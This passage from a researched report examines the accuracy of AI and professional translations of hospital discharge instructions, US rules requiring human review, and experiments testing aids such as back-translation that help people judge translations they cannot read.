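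Martos and colleagues counted an error as clinically important if it could delay care, impair it or harm the patient. In one translation, a nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach, became a "test tube". In another, an instruction for a worsening illness kept the words "I do not feel good" but left out the medicines to take. An instruction counts in the last two columns below if it had at least one such error.

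| Language | Sections with an important error, AI | Sections, professional | Whole instructions, AI | Whole instructions, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

In Spanish, the difference between 24 and 12 percent is 8 instructions against 4, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The Spanish AI text was about as complete and correct as the professional version and fell short mainly in fluency, which readers can judge for themselves. The system was useless for Somali, but its fluency averaged 2.1 out of 5, so readers would at least have noticed that something was wrong.

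More than half of the professionally translated Chinese instructions, which came from a vendor the hospital paid in the ordinary way, contained an error that could affect care. The scorers may have been strict, and a long document has more room for mistakes. Martos and colleagues also warn against comparing languages, since different people scored each one. Even so, a hospital that rejects AI and buys professional translations reduces its problem but still cannot check the work it receives.

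The hospital had compared the Microsoft system with a large language model beforehand, but on only two instructions per language. Its language staff preferred the Microsoft system, and its informatics leaders feared that a language model might invent content. The team then tried to improve the chosen system by training it on the hospital's own translated leaflets (1,917 in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese). Only the Vietnamese translations improved. Somali needed this kind of training most, but Microsoft had not enabled it for that language.

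Language models have produced better results, though mostly in easier conditions. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, 2026) reports a pilot of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 at a Boston hospital. Staff refined the prompt on small batches of real instructions, then used it to translate 100 others into Spanish. Two Spanish-speaking physicians and two certified medical interpreters scored the translations on five scales. Average scores were between 4.8 and 5.0 out of 5, and only one translation scored low enough to need a second look. However, the pilot tested only Spanish, the language in which every system does best, and included no human translations for comparison. The raters also gave almost everything a 5, so they may have missed differences that a side-by-side test would show.

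*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) tested less common languages but only four short texts. Hospital translators scored Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese translations from the versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate publicly available in September 2024. Copilot and Google Translate each produced potentially harmful text in two Albanian instructions and one Portuguese instruction, while ChatGPT-4 produced none. That last result depends on what a translator counts as harmful. In an Albanian instruction on bleeding in pregnancy, ChatGPT-4 left "fetal" out of "fetal heart rate", so a mother might think the doctors had checked only her own heart.

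The newest language model whose translations these researchers scored dates from November 2024. Models have improved a great deal since, so a hospital in late 2026 could probably get better translations than the figures above suggest. It is hard to judge how much better they would be for languages like Somali, which the older systems translated worst.

Public enthusiasm for AI translation has outpaced the published tests. In December 2026 Newton Emerson, a columnist for *The Irish Times*, presented it as a good news story, arguing that if it can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places. Hospitals in both parts of Ireland have been looking for translation technology. Digital Health's *Translation tech for patients trialled in Northern Ireland* (2024) described a six-month pilot of a handheld translation device in the Southern Health and Social Care Trust. Waterford News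 & Star's *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times* (2026) reported that the Dublin hospital was exploring technology for patients with little or no English.

If a translation device worked well in conversation, that would be weak evidence about written instructions. In conversation, a patient who misunderstands may look puzzled or give an answer that makes no sense, and the nurse can then rephrase the question. When the patient reads instructions at home, the nurse isn't there to notice the confusion and correct it.

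### What a human editor adds in each language

*Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, October 2025) compared three ways of translating 20 texts from a children's hospital: ChatGPT-4o alone, professional translators working from the English, and post-editing, in which other professionals from the same certified company corrected ChatGPT-4o's translation. The texts averaged 75 words and had a reading level of about tenth to twelfth grade.

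Forty-two people scored the translations in six languages without knowing who or what had produced them. The table compares the scores with those for professional translation and gives the average time the translators recorded per text.

| Language | ChatGPT-4o alone | After post-editing | Minutes to post-edit | Minutes to translate from the English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Generally lower | Similar overall | 3.5 | 18.0 |
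| Armenian | Much lower | Higher overall | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Bengali | Similar | Higher overall | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Chinese | Generally lower | Similar overall | 7.4 | 18.8 |
| Somali | Much lower | Similar overall, but lower in adequacy and fluency | 3.9 | 21.0 |
| Spanish | Similar | Higher overall | 9.0 | 16.5 |

Among the languages for which the paper gives full figures, Armenian benefited most from human review. ChatGPT-4o's drafts scored 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, the edited versions 3.9 and the professional translations 3.6. The editing took effort, and the time saved, under two minutes, was too small to distinguish from chance. For a hospital, AI with human review can produce a good Armenian translation, but hardly a cheaper one.

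Editing matters less in Spanish and Bengali, but it still helps. On a five-point scale, the raters gave ChatGPT-4o's unedited Bengali 3.6 overall and the professional version 3.5. But when they chose among the unedited, edited and professional versions, they picked the edited Bengali 54 percent of the time and the unedited 22 percent. People comparing two acceptable translations side by side can clearly prefer one even if they would give both the same score. In Spanish, the edited texts scored 4.7 for adequacy and the professional ones 4.3.

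The Somali result is the most worrying, although the overall score looks fine. ChatGPT-4o's Somali was among its worst output, yet the editors spent 3.9 minutes per text, less than half the time they spent on the much better Spanish drafts. The edited Somali then scored below professional translation on both adequacy and fluency. One editor may have worked quickly, or an editor may have trusted a bad draft too much, a danger that Brewster and colleagues mention for people who check AI output. In either case the hospital would receive a Somali text marked as reviewed, and it could not check the quality of the review any more than that of the translation.

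Brewster and colleagues found that post-editing took 7.1 minutes on average, compared with 16.8 for professional translation. Patients would gain much less than this suggests, because the times exclude administration and waiting in the translation company's queue. Martos and colleagues note that a hospital may get a professional translation in 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional circumstances, but that several days is more common. When the wait is that long, saving the translator about ten minutes doesn't help a patient who goes home the same day.

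### Translators, clinicians and family caregivers as judges

Brewster and colleagues recruited three kinds of rater: 12 professional translators, 16 doctors and nurses, and 14 bilingual family caregivers found through the hospital's family advisory committee. All three groups scored meaning, the risk of clinical harm and overall quality, and the translators also scored adequacy and fluency. The researchers expected translators to care more about wording, and clinicians and caregivers to care more about whether the medical message came through.

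The main results average the three groups' ratings together, which is unfortunate because the caregivers are the most like the people who will use the text. But each language had only two or three caregivers, so one strict caregiver could shift the group's score. Agreement among all raters was only moderate in five of the six languages, and differences in dialect may be part of the reason.

Disagreements in the other studies show more clearly what each kind of judge contributes. In the Boston pilot, interpreters and physicians gave nearly identical average scores, but one reviewer marked down *conmoción cerebral* as a translation of "concussion". Further review found the term acceptable, since Spanish has several words for concussion. The word a particular mother knows depends on where she comes from, and a panel of experts cannot determine which one that is.

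Several versions had translated the name of a medicine, which Wu's translators wanted left in English so that the patient could identify it at the pharmacy. Portuguese readers might also not understand "PCP", the abbreviation American doctors use for a primary care physician. A doctor checking the text for accuracy could easily miss such problems, because a word can be correct and still confuse the patient.

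Clinicians are better placed than translators to judge the consequences of an error. The Seattle translators sometimes recognised an error without knowing whether it mattered, and left that judgement to the paediatricians. A patient's relative knows other things, such as whether a tired parent would understand the sentence.

Even the caregivers, however, differed from the recipients. Thirteen of the 14 rated their English as professional level or better, the group had lived in the United States for an average of 20 years, and they saw the English original beside each translation. The raters in Seattle and in Wu's study also had the English. Having the original makes raters good at finding errors, but their ratings show little about what a patient who has only the Somali translation would understand or do. Finding that out requires testing the translations with such patients.

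### What the US rule requires

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, bars discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Its regulations require hospitals to take reasonable steps to give people with limited English meaningful access to care. The clause on machine translation is section 92.201(c)(3) of title 45 in the federal code, which eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* reproduces. (The eCFR is the government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations.)

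A hospital that uses machine translation must have "a qualified human translator" review the result in any of three situations:

- the text is "critical to the rights, benefits, or meaningful access" of a person with limited English
- accuracy is essential
- the original contains "complex, non-literal or technical language"

Any one of these triggers is enough to require human review, and a discharge instruction will usually meet all three. The patient needs it to benefit from her treatment, a wrong dose can injure her, and terms like "nasogastric" are technical. Even "wean down" a medication would count as non-literal language. Brewster and colleagues suggest that fully automatic translation might be permissible for low-risk tasks such as scheduling appointments, in languages where it has been shown to work well. That is sensible policy, but it is unclear whether the regulation's wording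 allows it, since a patient who gets the wrong date misses her appointment.

The machine translation clause is less restrictive than it may look, because the preceding paragraph already obliges a hospital to use a qualified translator whenever the law requires it to translate something. The clause allows software to write the draft, so that the translator only has to check it. Brewster and colleagues tested this arrangement.

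The same regulations define a qualified translator by ability and do not require any particular certificate. She must have shown that she can read and write both languages well, translate accurately and impartially with the necessary specialist vocabulary, and follow translators' ethical principles, including confidentiality. A nurse who grew up speaking Somali is therefore not qualified merely because she is bilingual, though she could be if she has shown that she meets these requirements. The hospital has to judge whether a reviewer meets this standard, and it has the same difficulty doing so as it has when choosing a translator.

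Section 92.201 sets no minimum standard for the review. A qualified person appears to satisfy the rule equally by comparing the translation carefully with the English or by skimming it for four minutes. The section also requires language help to be "accurate and timely" but sets no time limit.

A federal court struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity but left the other provisions in force, according to *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026), a notice from IFEBP, an American association for employee benefits. The requirement for human review was unaffected and was still in the regulations on 20 July 2026.

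### When the alternative is no translation

The best argument against strict review is that it could keep patients from getting any translation, and most already get none. Wu and colleagues cite a recent finding that only 8 percent of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it. If review is required and a hospital can't find a reviewer before the patient leaves, it may give her only the English instructions, which she cannot read.

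Whether she would be better off with the unreviewed version depends on the language. Let *r* be the share of patients who get a reviewed translation in time. Let *a* be the chance that an unreviewed AI translation contains an important error, *b* the chance that a reviewed one does, and *e* the chance that a patient with only the English suffers a comparable problem. Giving everyone the unreviewed translation is better if

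*a* < *r* × *b* + (1 − *r*) × *e*

The values of *a* and *b* can come from Martos and colleagues' figures for whole instructions, using professional translation as a substitute for reviewed AI translation, and *r* can be the 8 percent. In Spanish, *a* is 0.24 and *b* is 0.12. Unreviewed translation is then better if *e* is above roughly 0.25, that is, if English instructions would cause problems for more than a quarter of the patients sent home with them. That seems likely for patients who cannot read English. In Chinese, *e* would have to be above about 0.91. In Somali it would have to exceed 1, which is impossible, so handing out that system's Somali translations would be worse than handing out English instructions even if the English failed every patient.

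These rough calculations treat an error in a translation as equal to the loss of the whole text. That could overstate the harm of an error, because one mistake in an instruction of 243 words may leave the rest useful, while a patient who can't read English gets nothing from a page of it. But it could also understate the harm, because she knows to ask someone about the English and may not think to ask about a wrong translation. The figures for *a* come from an older system, and a better one would strengthen the case for unreviewed translation.

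Patients still encounter machine translation when a hospital withholds an official translation. Carreras Tartak notes that clinicians who try to translate instructions often turn informally to tools such as Google Translate, which hospitals generally have not approved and cannot audit. Taira and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a mechanism for written translation at many hospitals. The problem also exists in the United Kingdom, where Imperial College London describes families in north-west London who receive discharge information in English or through informal, unverified translation. A patient can also photograph the English page and translate it with her phone, in which case nobody at the hospital will see what she reads.

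All this is a good reason to change how hospitals arrange reviews, but a weaker reason to drop them. Hospitals fail to provide translations for many reasons besides review, so the 8 percent figure doesn't show how much review reduces provision. Some hospitals provide translations far more often. *Pediatric emergency department discharge instructions for Spanish-speaking families* reports that 61 percent of 11,545 visits with a request for a Spanish interpreter ended with written instructions in Spanish. At that rate, the threshold for *e* in the Spanish example rises from 25 to about 42 percent, which weakens the case for skipping review.

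One hospital service raised the share of patients with limited English who received translated discharge instructions from 12 to 77 percent in 18 months, mainly by teaching staff how to order a translation and introducing standard instructions in Spanish. Among Spanish speakers, the share rose from 16 to 96 percent. They made up two thirds of the patients, so if that mix stayed the same, the share among speakers of other languages must have risen from about 4 to about 40 percent, a large gain that still left most of them without a translation.

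Reviewing templates in advance is the easiest way to save work. Of the 34 Seattle instructions, 27 consisted entirely of template text. A hospital can have a translator review each template once and use it for thousands of patients, so that only the sentences written for an individual need checking at discharge. Khoong and colleagues describe a hospital that did this in 2018, introducing standard instructions in English in March and in Spanish and Chinese in August.

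For the rest, a translator has to be available when patients leave. At the speed Brewster and colleagues measured, post-editing a 243-word instruction would take about 23 minutes, so one translator could review about twenty in an eight-hour shift. A big hospital could keep a Spanish reviewer busy. No hospital will employ a Tigrinya translator for one patient a week, but many hospitals could share a remote one, much as they already share interpreters by telephone and video.

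That still leaves nights, emergencies and languages with hardly any qualified translators. AI often does worst in those same languages, so review would help most there. The regulation already makes an exception for spoken communication in an emergency that threatens someone's safety. A hospital may then rely on an unqualified adult until a qualified interpreter arrives and confirms or supplements what was said. The regulation has no such exception for written text.

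A similar exception would make sense for discharge instructions under certain conditions. The hospital would first have to test the AI system in the patient's language, because a language's reputation for being easy or hard to translate is a poor guide. Brewster and colleagues expected trouble in Bengali and found little, while Arabic and Chinese did worse than expected. The patient would get the provisional translation together with the English, and a sentence in her own language, checked in advance, saying that nobody had yet reviewed the translation and whom to call. A translator would review the translation the next day, and an interpreter would call her if the translator had changed anything important.

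Without the duty to review, hospitals would have little reason to have translations checked. Review means paying a translator and keeping the patient waiting, while an unreviewed Somali page is free and looks just as good to the hospital. But the present rule also creates a bad incentive to hand out English instructions instead of an unreviewed translation. The unreviewed translation is written evidence that the hospital broke the rule, whereas handing out English is what most hospitals do and is probably less likely to draw a complaint.

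## Experiments in checking a translation one cannot read

Software can give a doctor some idea of whether a translation is sound, even if she cannot read it. Several experiments have tested whether such software helps people make better decisions. Most participants play a sender, who reads only the original and must decide whether the recipient should get the translation. A buyer like the clinic is in this position whenever a finished leaflet arrives.

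### Five aids for a sender

The quickest aid is quality estimation, software that scores a translation without a correct one to compare it with. Developers train it on translations that people have rated, so it learns to predict the rating a new one would get. COMET-QE, a well-known example, takes the original and the translation and produces a number between −1 and 1. A doctor can do little with a score of 0.09, so researchers may turn the number into a verdict in words.

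Software of the same kind can also highlight the words in the translation that are probably wrong, coloured by severity. A sender who knows no Spanish can then see which words are suspect, but not what they mean. A language model can also take both texts and describe the translation's quality in a few English sentences. These are easy to read, but the sender has to trust the model about a language she doesn't know.

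Back-translation leaves more of the judgement to her. Software translates the Spanish back into English, and she compares the result with what she wrote. Many people already do this with Google Translate, where reversing the direction takes one click.

The fifth aid, a question-and-answer table, builds on back-translation. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, describe the method, which works as follows:

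1. A language model breaks the original sentence into separate facts, and a second program discards any that contradict the sentence.
2. A language model writes questions about the remaining facts, on average three or four per sentence.
3. The model answers the questions from the original.
4. Translation software turns the translation back into English, and the model answers the same questions from that text.
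5. A program compares each pair of answers. A mismatch suggests an error.

The sender can look at the table or at a single score. With *N* questions, where *a*<sub>i</sub> is the answer from the original, *b*<sub>i</sub> the answer from the back-translation and *D* their similarity, the score is the average

AskQE = (1/*N*) Σ *D*(*a*<sub>i</sub>, *b*<sub>i</sub>)

Ki and colleagues tested the score on biomedical translations in which professional translators had marked the errors. Accepting or rejecting translations by this score matched the professionals' judgement in 75.75 percent of cases, compared with 68.85 percent for a plain similarity score between original and back-translation and 63.77 percent for the better of two quality estimation systems. A statistical rule, rather than a person, sorted the scores into "accept" and "reject". Agreement was 75.75 percent when the program compared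 answers by counting shared words, but only 63.77 percent when it measured how similar their meanings were. The method also had difficulty with changes of degree, such as "small" becoming "very small".

### Doctors and Chinese discharge instructions

The earliest test in a hospital setting involved two of the aids. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, recruited 65 doctors who knew no Chinese and showed them 28 sentences from discharge instructions at a San Francisco hospital, each with a Chinese version from Google Translate. The doctors had to decide whether they would give the translation to a patient who reads only Chinese. They first decided without help, then judged the same sentences again, 35 doctors with a back-translation and the other 30 with a quality estimate. The estimate was one of three verdicts: the meaning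 was consistent with the original, most of it survived, or significant parts were missing.

Three bilingual doctors had judged beforehand which translations were adequate and how much clinical risk each posed. They found 13 of the 28 inadequate. The share was high because the researchers had picked difficult sentences.

They measured the decisions in two ways. Accuracy is the share of correct decisions. Confidence-weighted accuracy also uses each doctor's confidence *c*<sub>i</sub> in decision *i*, from 1 to 5:

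accuracy = (1/*N*) Σ [1 if decision *i* is right, otherwise 0]

confidence-weighted accuracy = (1/*N*) Σ *s*<sub>i</sub> × *c*<sub>i</sub>/5, where *s*<sub>i</sub> is +1 if the decision is right and −1 if it is wrong

A correct decision made with full confidence adds 1, and a wrong one subtracts 1. With the lowest confidence, a decision adds or subtracts only 0.2. The measure is meant to reward people for knowing when they are right, but an aid can also raise the score merely by making them more confident. For example, someone who is right 60 percent of the time averages 0.04 by always reporting the lowest confidence and 0.20 by always reporting the highest. Back-translation may raise scores this way. Mehandru and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which it made people booking a hotel room in a foreign language more confident without improving their translations.

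By this measure, quality estimation helped the doctors more than back-translation did. It raised their average from 0.112 to 0.196, while back-translation raised it from 0.079 to 0.086, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Back-translation, however, helped more with dangerous errors. The table shows the share of doctors who correctly withheld a faulty translation, for the seven sentences the paper lists.

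| What the English said | Risk of the Chinese version | Withheld with back-translation | Withheld with quality estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of epilepsy and three drugs to take | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Start two antibiotics at stated doses | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| A "vasovagal response" caused the fainting | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
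| The painkiller causes drowsiness, so don't drink or drive | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The quality estimates explain much of the gap. Of the nine translations that carried at least a moderate risk, the software rated two as consistent with the original. It gave both high-risk translations the middle rating, meaning that most of the meaning had survived. That rating may be accurate even when one wrong word changes what the surgeons did to a knee. Because it covers the whole sentence, the doctor can't tell from it whether the missing part is a minor detail or a drug.

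Back-translation let doctors see errors in a translation they could not read. In the epilepsy sentence, the Chinese gave the diagnosis as something like "seizure of seizure" and fused the name of a drug with the word "bridge", which in the original meant a short course of treatment. Almost every doctor who saw the back-translation of that sentence withheld the Chinese version.

Back-translation was weaker with good translations, where doctors with the quality estimate made better decisions. Back-translated English is often clumsy even if the Chinese is fine. One sentence came back as "You are in the hospital because you lose consciousness after the vein injection". The doctor can't tell whether the Chinese is equally awkward or only the translation back into English is.

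Which aid is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Both measures give equal weight to withholding a harmless sentence and handing over a wrong dose. A hospital with a translator on call should prefer the aid that exposes the wrong dose, because staff can send the doubtful sentences to the translator. False alarms do much more harm if a patient whose translation is withheld gets only English.

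The doctors had more confidence in the quality estimate, rating it 2.6 out of 5 for use in their work, against 1.6 for Google Translate, the system behind the back-translations. Most wanted an aid that would tell them plainly whether the translation was correct, explain where the errors were, and sort the errors into medical categories. But the quality estimate let through more of the dangerous errors than back-translation did. *Reliable emergency room translations might be job for humans, AI together* (Herd, 2024) quotes Marine Carpuat, one of the researchers, warning that the strategies people develop on their own, such as back-translation, "can be misleading". The experiment supports that warning too, since seven in ten doctors with a back-translation would still have handed over the faulty sentence about ibuprofen and aspirin.

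### Four aids compared on COVID-19 advice

Two years later, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared error highlights, written explanations, back-translation and question-and-answer tables. They recruited 73 people in the United States who spoke fluent English and little or no Spanish, and kept 72 responses. Each participant imagined having a Spanish-speaking neighbour during the pandemic and marked 20 Spanish translations of English sentences about COVID-19 as either "safe to share as-is" or "needs bilingual review before sharing". Participants judged each translation first with only the English sentence beside it, then again after seeing one of the four aids, assigned at random.

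Ten of the translations were safe: five had no error, and five had a minor one, such as a misspelling or an odd word order. In the ten unsafe ones, a language model had inserted an error, usually by changing the meaning of a word or leaving something out. Five bilingual people decided which translations were safe. They all agreed on the safe ones but split about four to one, on average, on the unsafe ones, so a bilingual reader might have agreed with some of the participants' "mistakes".

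The last two columns count decisions out of 360 for each aid.

| Aid | Accuracy before and after | Confidence-weighted accuracy before and after | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% → 64.7% | 0.156 → 0.239 | 52 | 36 |
| Written explanation | 63.4% → 69.3% | 0.232 → 0.353 | 69 | 48 |
| Back-translation | 60.3% → 71.6% | 0.188 → 0.388 | 68 | 26 |
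| Question-and-answer table | 65.9% → 76.5% | 0.282 → 0.488 | 68 | 28 |

Average accuracy rose by 8.3 percentage points. The gain from highlights, 5.4 points, was too small to rule out chance. This is unsurprising because the highlights marked Spanish words that the participants couldn't read. One participant called highlighting a word without giving its meaning "so pointless".

Back-translation improved accuracy by 11.3 points and the question-and-answer table by 10.6. Ki and colleagues conclude that the table worked best. Its users had the highest final scores, but they were already scoring higher before they saw it, and the final difference between them and the back-translation group was not statistically significant. Each aid had only 18 users. It is safer to conclude that both helped about equally, and that a sender who already has back-translation may gain little from adding questions.

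Explanations from the language model corrected as many wrong decisions as back-translation did, but they led participants to switch from a right answer to a wrong one almost twice as often. This switch, which the researchers call over-reliance, happened in 13.3 percent of decisions with an explanation, 10.0 percent with highlights, 7.8 percent with the table and 7.2 percent with back-translation. Participants still found the explanations as helpful as the other two textual aids, rating all three 4.39 out of 5. One participant praised the explanations by saying, "Gave me the answers. I don't know Spanish." People who see an aid as a source of answers have no reason to reject it when it is wrong.

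With every aid, participants kept a wrong decision more often than they abandoned a right one. In the highlights group, they kept a wrong decision in about a quarter of all cases.

They were also much better with good translations than with bad ones. Without any aid they judged 73.3 percent of the safe translations correctly but only 50.9 percent of the unsafe ones, about what a coin would achieve. Part of the gap comes from a general inclination to approve, since anyone who called everything safe would get all the safe ones right and all the unsafe ones wrong. The aids changed the figures as follows:

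| Aid | Safe translations judged correctly | Unsafe translations judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 50.9% |
| Error highlights | 75.3% | 54.6% |
| Written explanation | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Back-translation | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Question-and-answer table | 84.8% | 68.7% |

Even with the table, people approved nearly a third of the unsafe translations. How much this matters depends on how common such translations are. In the experiment, half were unsafe. If only 10 in 100 were, a sender who performed as these participants did with the table would approve 3 of the 10 and send the other 7 for bilingual review, along with about 14 of the 90 safe ones. A translator would read about 21 texts rather than all 100, and 3 unsafe translations would reach readers, compared with 10 if nothing were checked. This filter would be useful to a clinic that can pay for some review but not all. At a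 clinic with no reviewer, about 14 safe translations would be withheld from their readers.

The calculation is probably too optimistic for daily work. Participants knew they were taking a test and earned a bonus if they got more than 70 percent correct. A receptionist who has approved fifty translations in a row without hearing of a problem is likely to look less closely at the next one.

### An error that comes back as the right word

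Back-translation can fail without any sign of trouble. Suppose a leaflet for patients who have had surgery contains this invented sentence:

"Tell the nurse about any discharge after your operation, and avoid aspirin for two weeks."

"Discharge" here means fluid leaking from the wound, a possible sign of infection. Spanish would use a word such as *secreción*. But "discharge" also means release from hospital, for which the Spanish is *alta*, and a translation system that expects hospital vocabulary might choose that. Suppose it also writes "two days" instead of "two weeks":

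"Informe a la enfermera sobre cualquier alta después de su operación y evite la aspirina durante dos días."

A patient who reads this learns that she should tell the nurse when a hospital releases her. If her wound starts to leak, the leaflet gives her no reason to call. Translated back into English, the sentence reads:

"Tell the nurse about any discharge after your operation, and avoid aspirin for two days."

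The sender can spot the wrong number of days. She cannot spot *alta*, because the English word is exactly the one she wrote. Let *g* stand for translation from Spanish into English. Then

*g*(*secreción*) = *g*(*alta*) = "discharge"

and the check gives the same result whichever Spanish word the system chose. This can happen whenever one word in the original has two meanings that the other language keeps apart. (The system might instead return "hospital discharge", which would give the error away, but the sender can't count on it.)

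A question-and-answer table for this sentence might look like this:

| Question | From the original | From the back-translation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom should you tell? | The nurse | The nurse | Match |
| What should you tell her about? | Any discharge | Any discharge | Match, although the Spanish is wrong |
| What should you avoid? | Aspirin | Aspirin | Match |
| For how long? | Two weeks | Two days | Mismatch |

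If only identical answers count as similar, the score is 3/4, or 0.75. The aspirin error is easy to see in the table, where "two weeks" appears beside "two days". The sender has it corrected and runs the check again. The score is now a perfect 1, but *alta* is still in the translation. More questions wouldn't help, because the two English texts are now the same and any question would have the same answer in both.

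Ki and colleagues anticipated that back-translation might hide errors but thought the risk minor. They assumed that a good translation system was unlikely to do this, and that at worst it would add new errors and make senders too cautious. But a better system would not expose the error in the example, because "discharge" is a correct translation of *alta*. Ki and colleagues also tried having the model answer the questions directly from the translation, which could in principle expose *alta*, but found that this was worse at telling critical errors from minor ones.

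A simpler remedy is to remove the ambiguity before translation. If the English says "any fluid or pus leaking from the wound", the translator has no reason to write *alta*. But the sender has to notice that her word is ambiguous, which is difficult when she has used it in one sense all day.

Sometimes the back-translation shows a difference and the sender dismisses it. The Virginia health department's Spanish sentence about the vaccine would probably have come back as "not necessary" instead of "not required". A busy official might well have thought the two equivalent.

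### Checks that share the translator's mistakes

A second AI model is more useful as a checker the less its errors overlap with the first model's. Models learn from much the same public text, so if the context of a hospital leaflet makes *alta* a likely word for one model, it may be likely for the other too. A model that translates the Spanish back into English can also hide errors by correcting them. It produces the most probable English for the Spanish it is given, and that English may leave out a small error in the Spanish.

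Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, demonstrated this repair with manuals for farm machinery. He trained a small language model on one manufacturer's manuals to translate other languages back into English. He then planted errors in translated instructions in 24 languages, for example by changing a number, deleting a "not" or weakening "must" to "should". Many errors that had appeared in the untrained model's back-translations were missing from the trained model's, especially the weakened obligations, while scores for translation quality rose. The model had become better at writing the manufacturer's English, even where the faulty translation no longer supported it.

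Oksanen also trained the same model to read the English and the translation side by side and report differences. This checker found most of the planted errors but was weak on units, and on real Finnish translations most of its alarms were false. A simple program that compares numbers and units caught the changes it was built for, but it also flagged harmless rewording. Such a program does not need to understand either language, and it would have flagged the weight limit that changed from 5 pounds to 5 kilograms.

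The model was tiny by current standards, and the test manuals repeated a lot of text from the training manuals. But hospital leaflets are repetitive in the same way, so a hospital that trained a back-translator on its own leaflets would risk getting familiar sentences back whatever the Somali text meant.

*Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models and found evidence against the idea that a model's back-translation hides its own errors. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, translated 22 medical documents into eight languages. The study then compared back-translations by the same model with those by a different one. If back-translating with the same model hid errors, those versions should have been closer to the original. The average difference on an automatic similarity scale was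 only 0.0009.

This counts against the idea that a model is especially lenient towards its own work. It is much weaker evidence about errors that all the models share, because switching models would not expose them. Any of the four could turn *alta* into "discharge", for example. The similarity scores also cover whole documents, so one wrong word barely changes them. Anyaegbuna and colleagues take the strong agreement among the four models' translations as further evidence of quality. That would be convincing if the models made their errors independently, but the experiment did not establish that they do.

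Two automatic checks that work differently can still catch mostly the same errors. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested checks on English translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, using 3,000 passages with an unusually high share of risky ones. When each check could flag a fifth of the passages for review, back-translation caught 139 major errors and a score based mainly on how unusual the original was caught 147. Both caught 128 of these errors. Together they found 158 of roughly 207 major errors, or 76 percent. If their misses had been independent, they would have found about 90 percent.

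Back-translation is more dependable for comparing whole systems than for approving a single sentence. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) ranked six versions of leading open models by how well they preserved English text when translating it into other languages and back. The ranking correlated at 0.94 with ratings by ordinary users. When told to translate faithfully, the strongest models also tended to reproduce awkward phrasing, which weakens the worry that models repair errors during back-translation. Oksanen reports that in older research, round-trip scores agreed well with human ratings of whole systems but only weakly with ratings of single sentences.

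Before buying a translation system, a clinic could have each candidate translate a dozen leaflets into the target language and back, then reject those that return nonsense. For rarer languages, it has few alternatives. According to *M-GATE* (2026), language models that judge translations directly are least reliable in languages with little digital text, while a round trip mixes the errors of both directions. If a leaflet translated into Somali comes back garbled, the fault may be in the Somali or in the translation back. The experiments with human senders used Spanish and Chinese, so nobody knows how well people would cope with the extra errors in rarer languages.

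### People who read only the translation

In these experiments, the participants most like real recipients are people who receive a foreign message in their own language, as did the museum visitors whom Xiao and colleagues tested. Visitors who didn't speak Spanish often relied on a faulty translation without much confidence in it, because they didn't know what else to do. Those who had been misled by an error were more likely to report comparing the Spanish with the English, but this didn't help visitors who knew too little Spanish.

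Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, examined whether people can learn where a system fails. Their 45 participants heard French passages, read a machine translation into English and chose which sentences a professional should translate again. A program then tried to answer a question from the resulting text. Participants earned up to 12 points for a right answer, with fewer points for every sentence they sent to the professional, and lost 6 if they missed the crucial error. The clinic has a similar problem when it must choose which parts of a translation to have reviewed on a small budget.

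Participants with fair or good French improved over the 16 passages, but those with only basic French did not, and tended to send more and more sentences for retranslation as a precaution. Highlighting likely errors produced the most right answers (70 percent, against 65 percent without help) but also the lowest average score (38.5 points, against 46.9), because people sent almost anything highlighted to the professional and lost points for it. The highlights were also better than a real user could expect, because the software that made them had a correct English text to work from. With 15 people per group, the differences are suggestive at best.

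These participants could hear the French, but a patient with a Somali leaflet may have no original to compare it with, and most of the aids would have to be redesigned for her. Ki and colleagues point out that back-translation would not suit a recipient, since it produces text in the language she cannot read. An explanation would have to be in Somali, so she would have to trust a second machine-written text to judge the first.

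In both sender experiments, as in the hospital studies, bilingual people who could see the English judged the translations. Back-translation also hides some of what a reader would notice at once. Spanish has a familiar and a formal word for "you", and both come back into English as "you", so the back-translation doesn't show when a leaflet addresses an elderly patient as if she were a child. Mehandru and colleagues asked their doctors to rate how much of each sentence a patient who reads only Chinese would understand, but they left the patients' side to future work, so the doctors' guesses can't be compared with answers from such patients.

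## Testing a text on its readers before release: medicine leaflets, questionnaires and easy-to-read text

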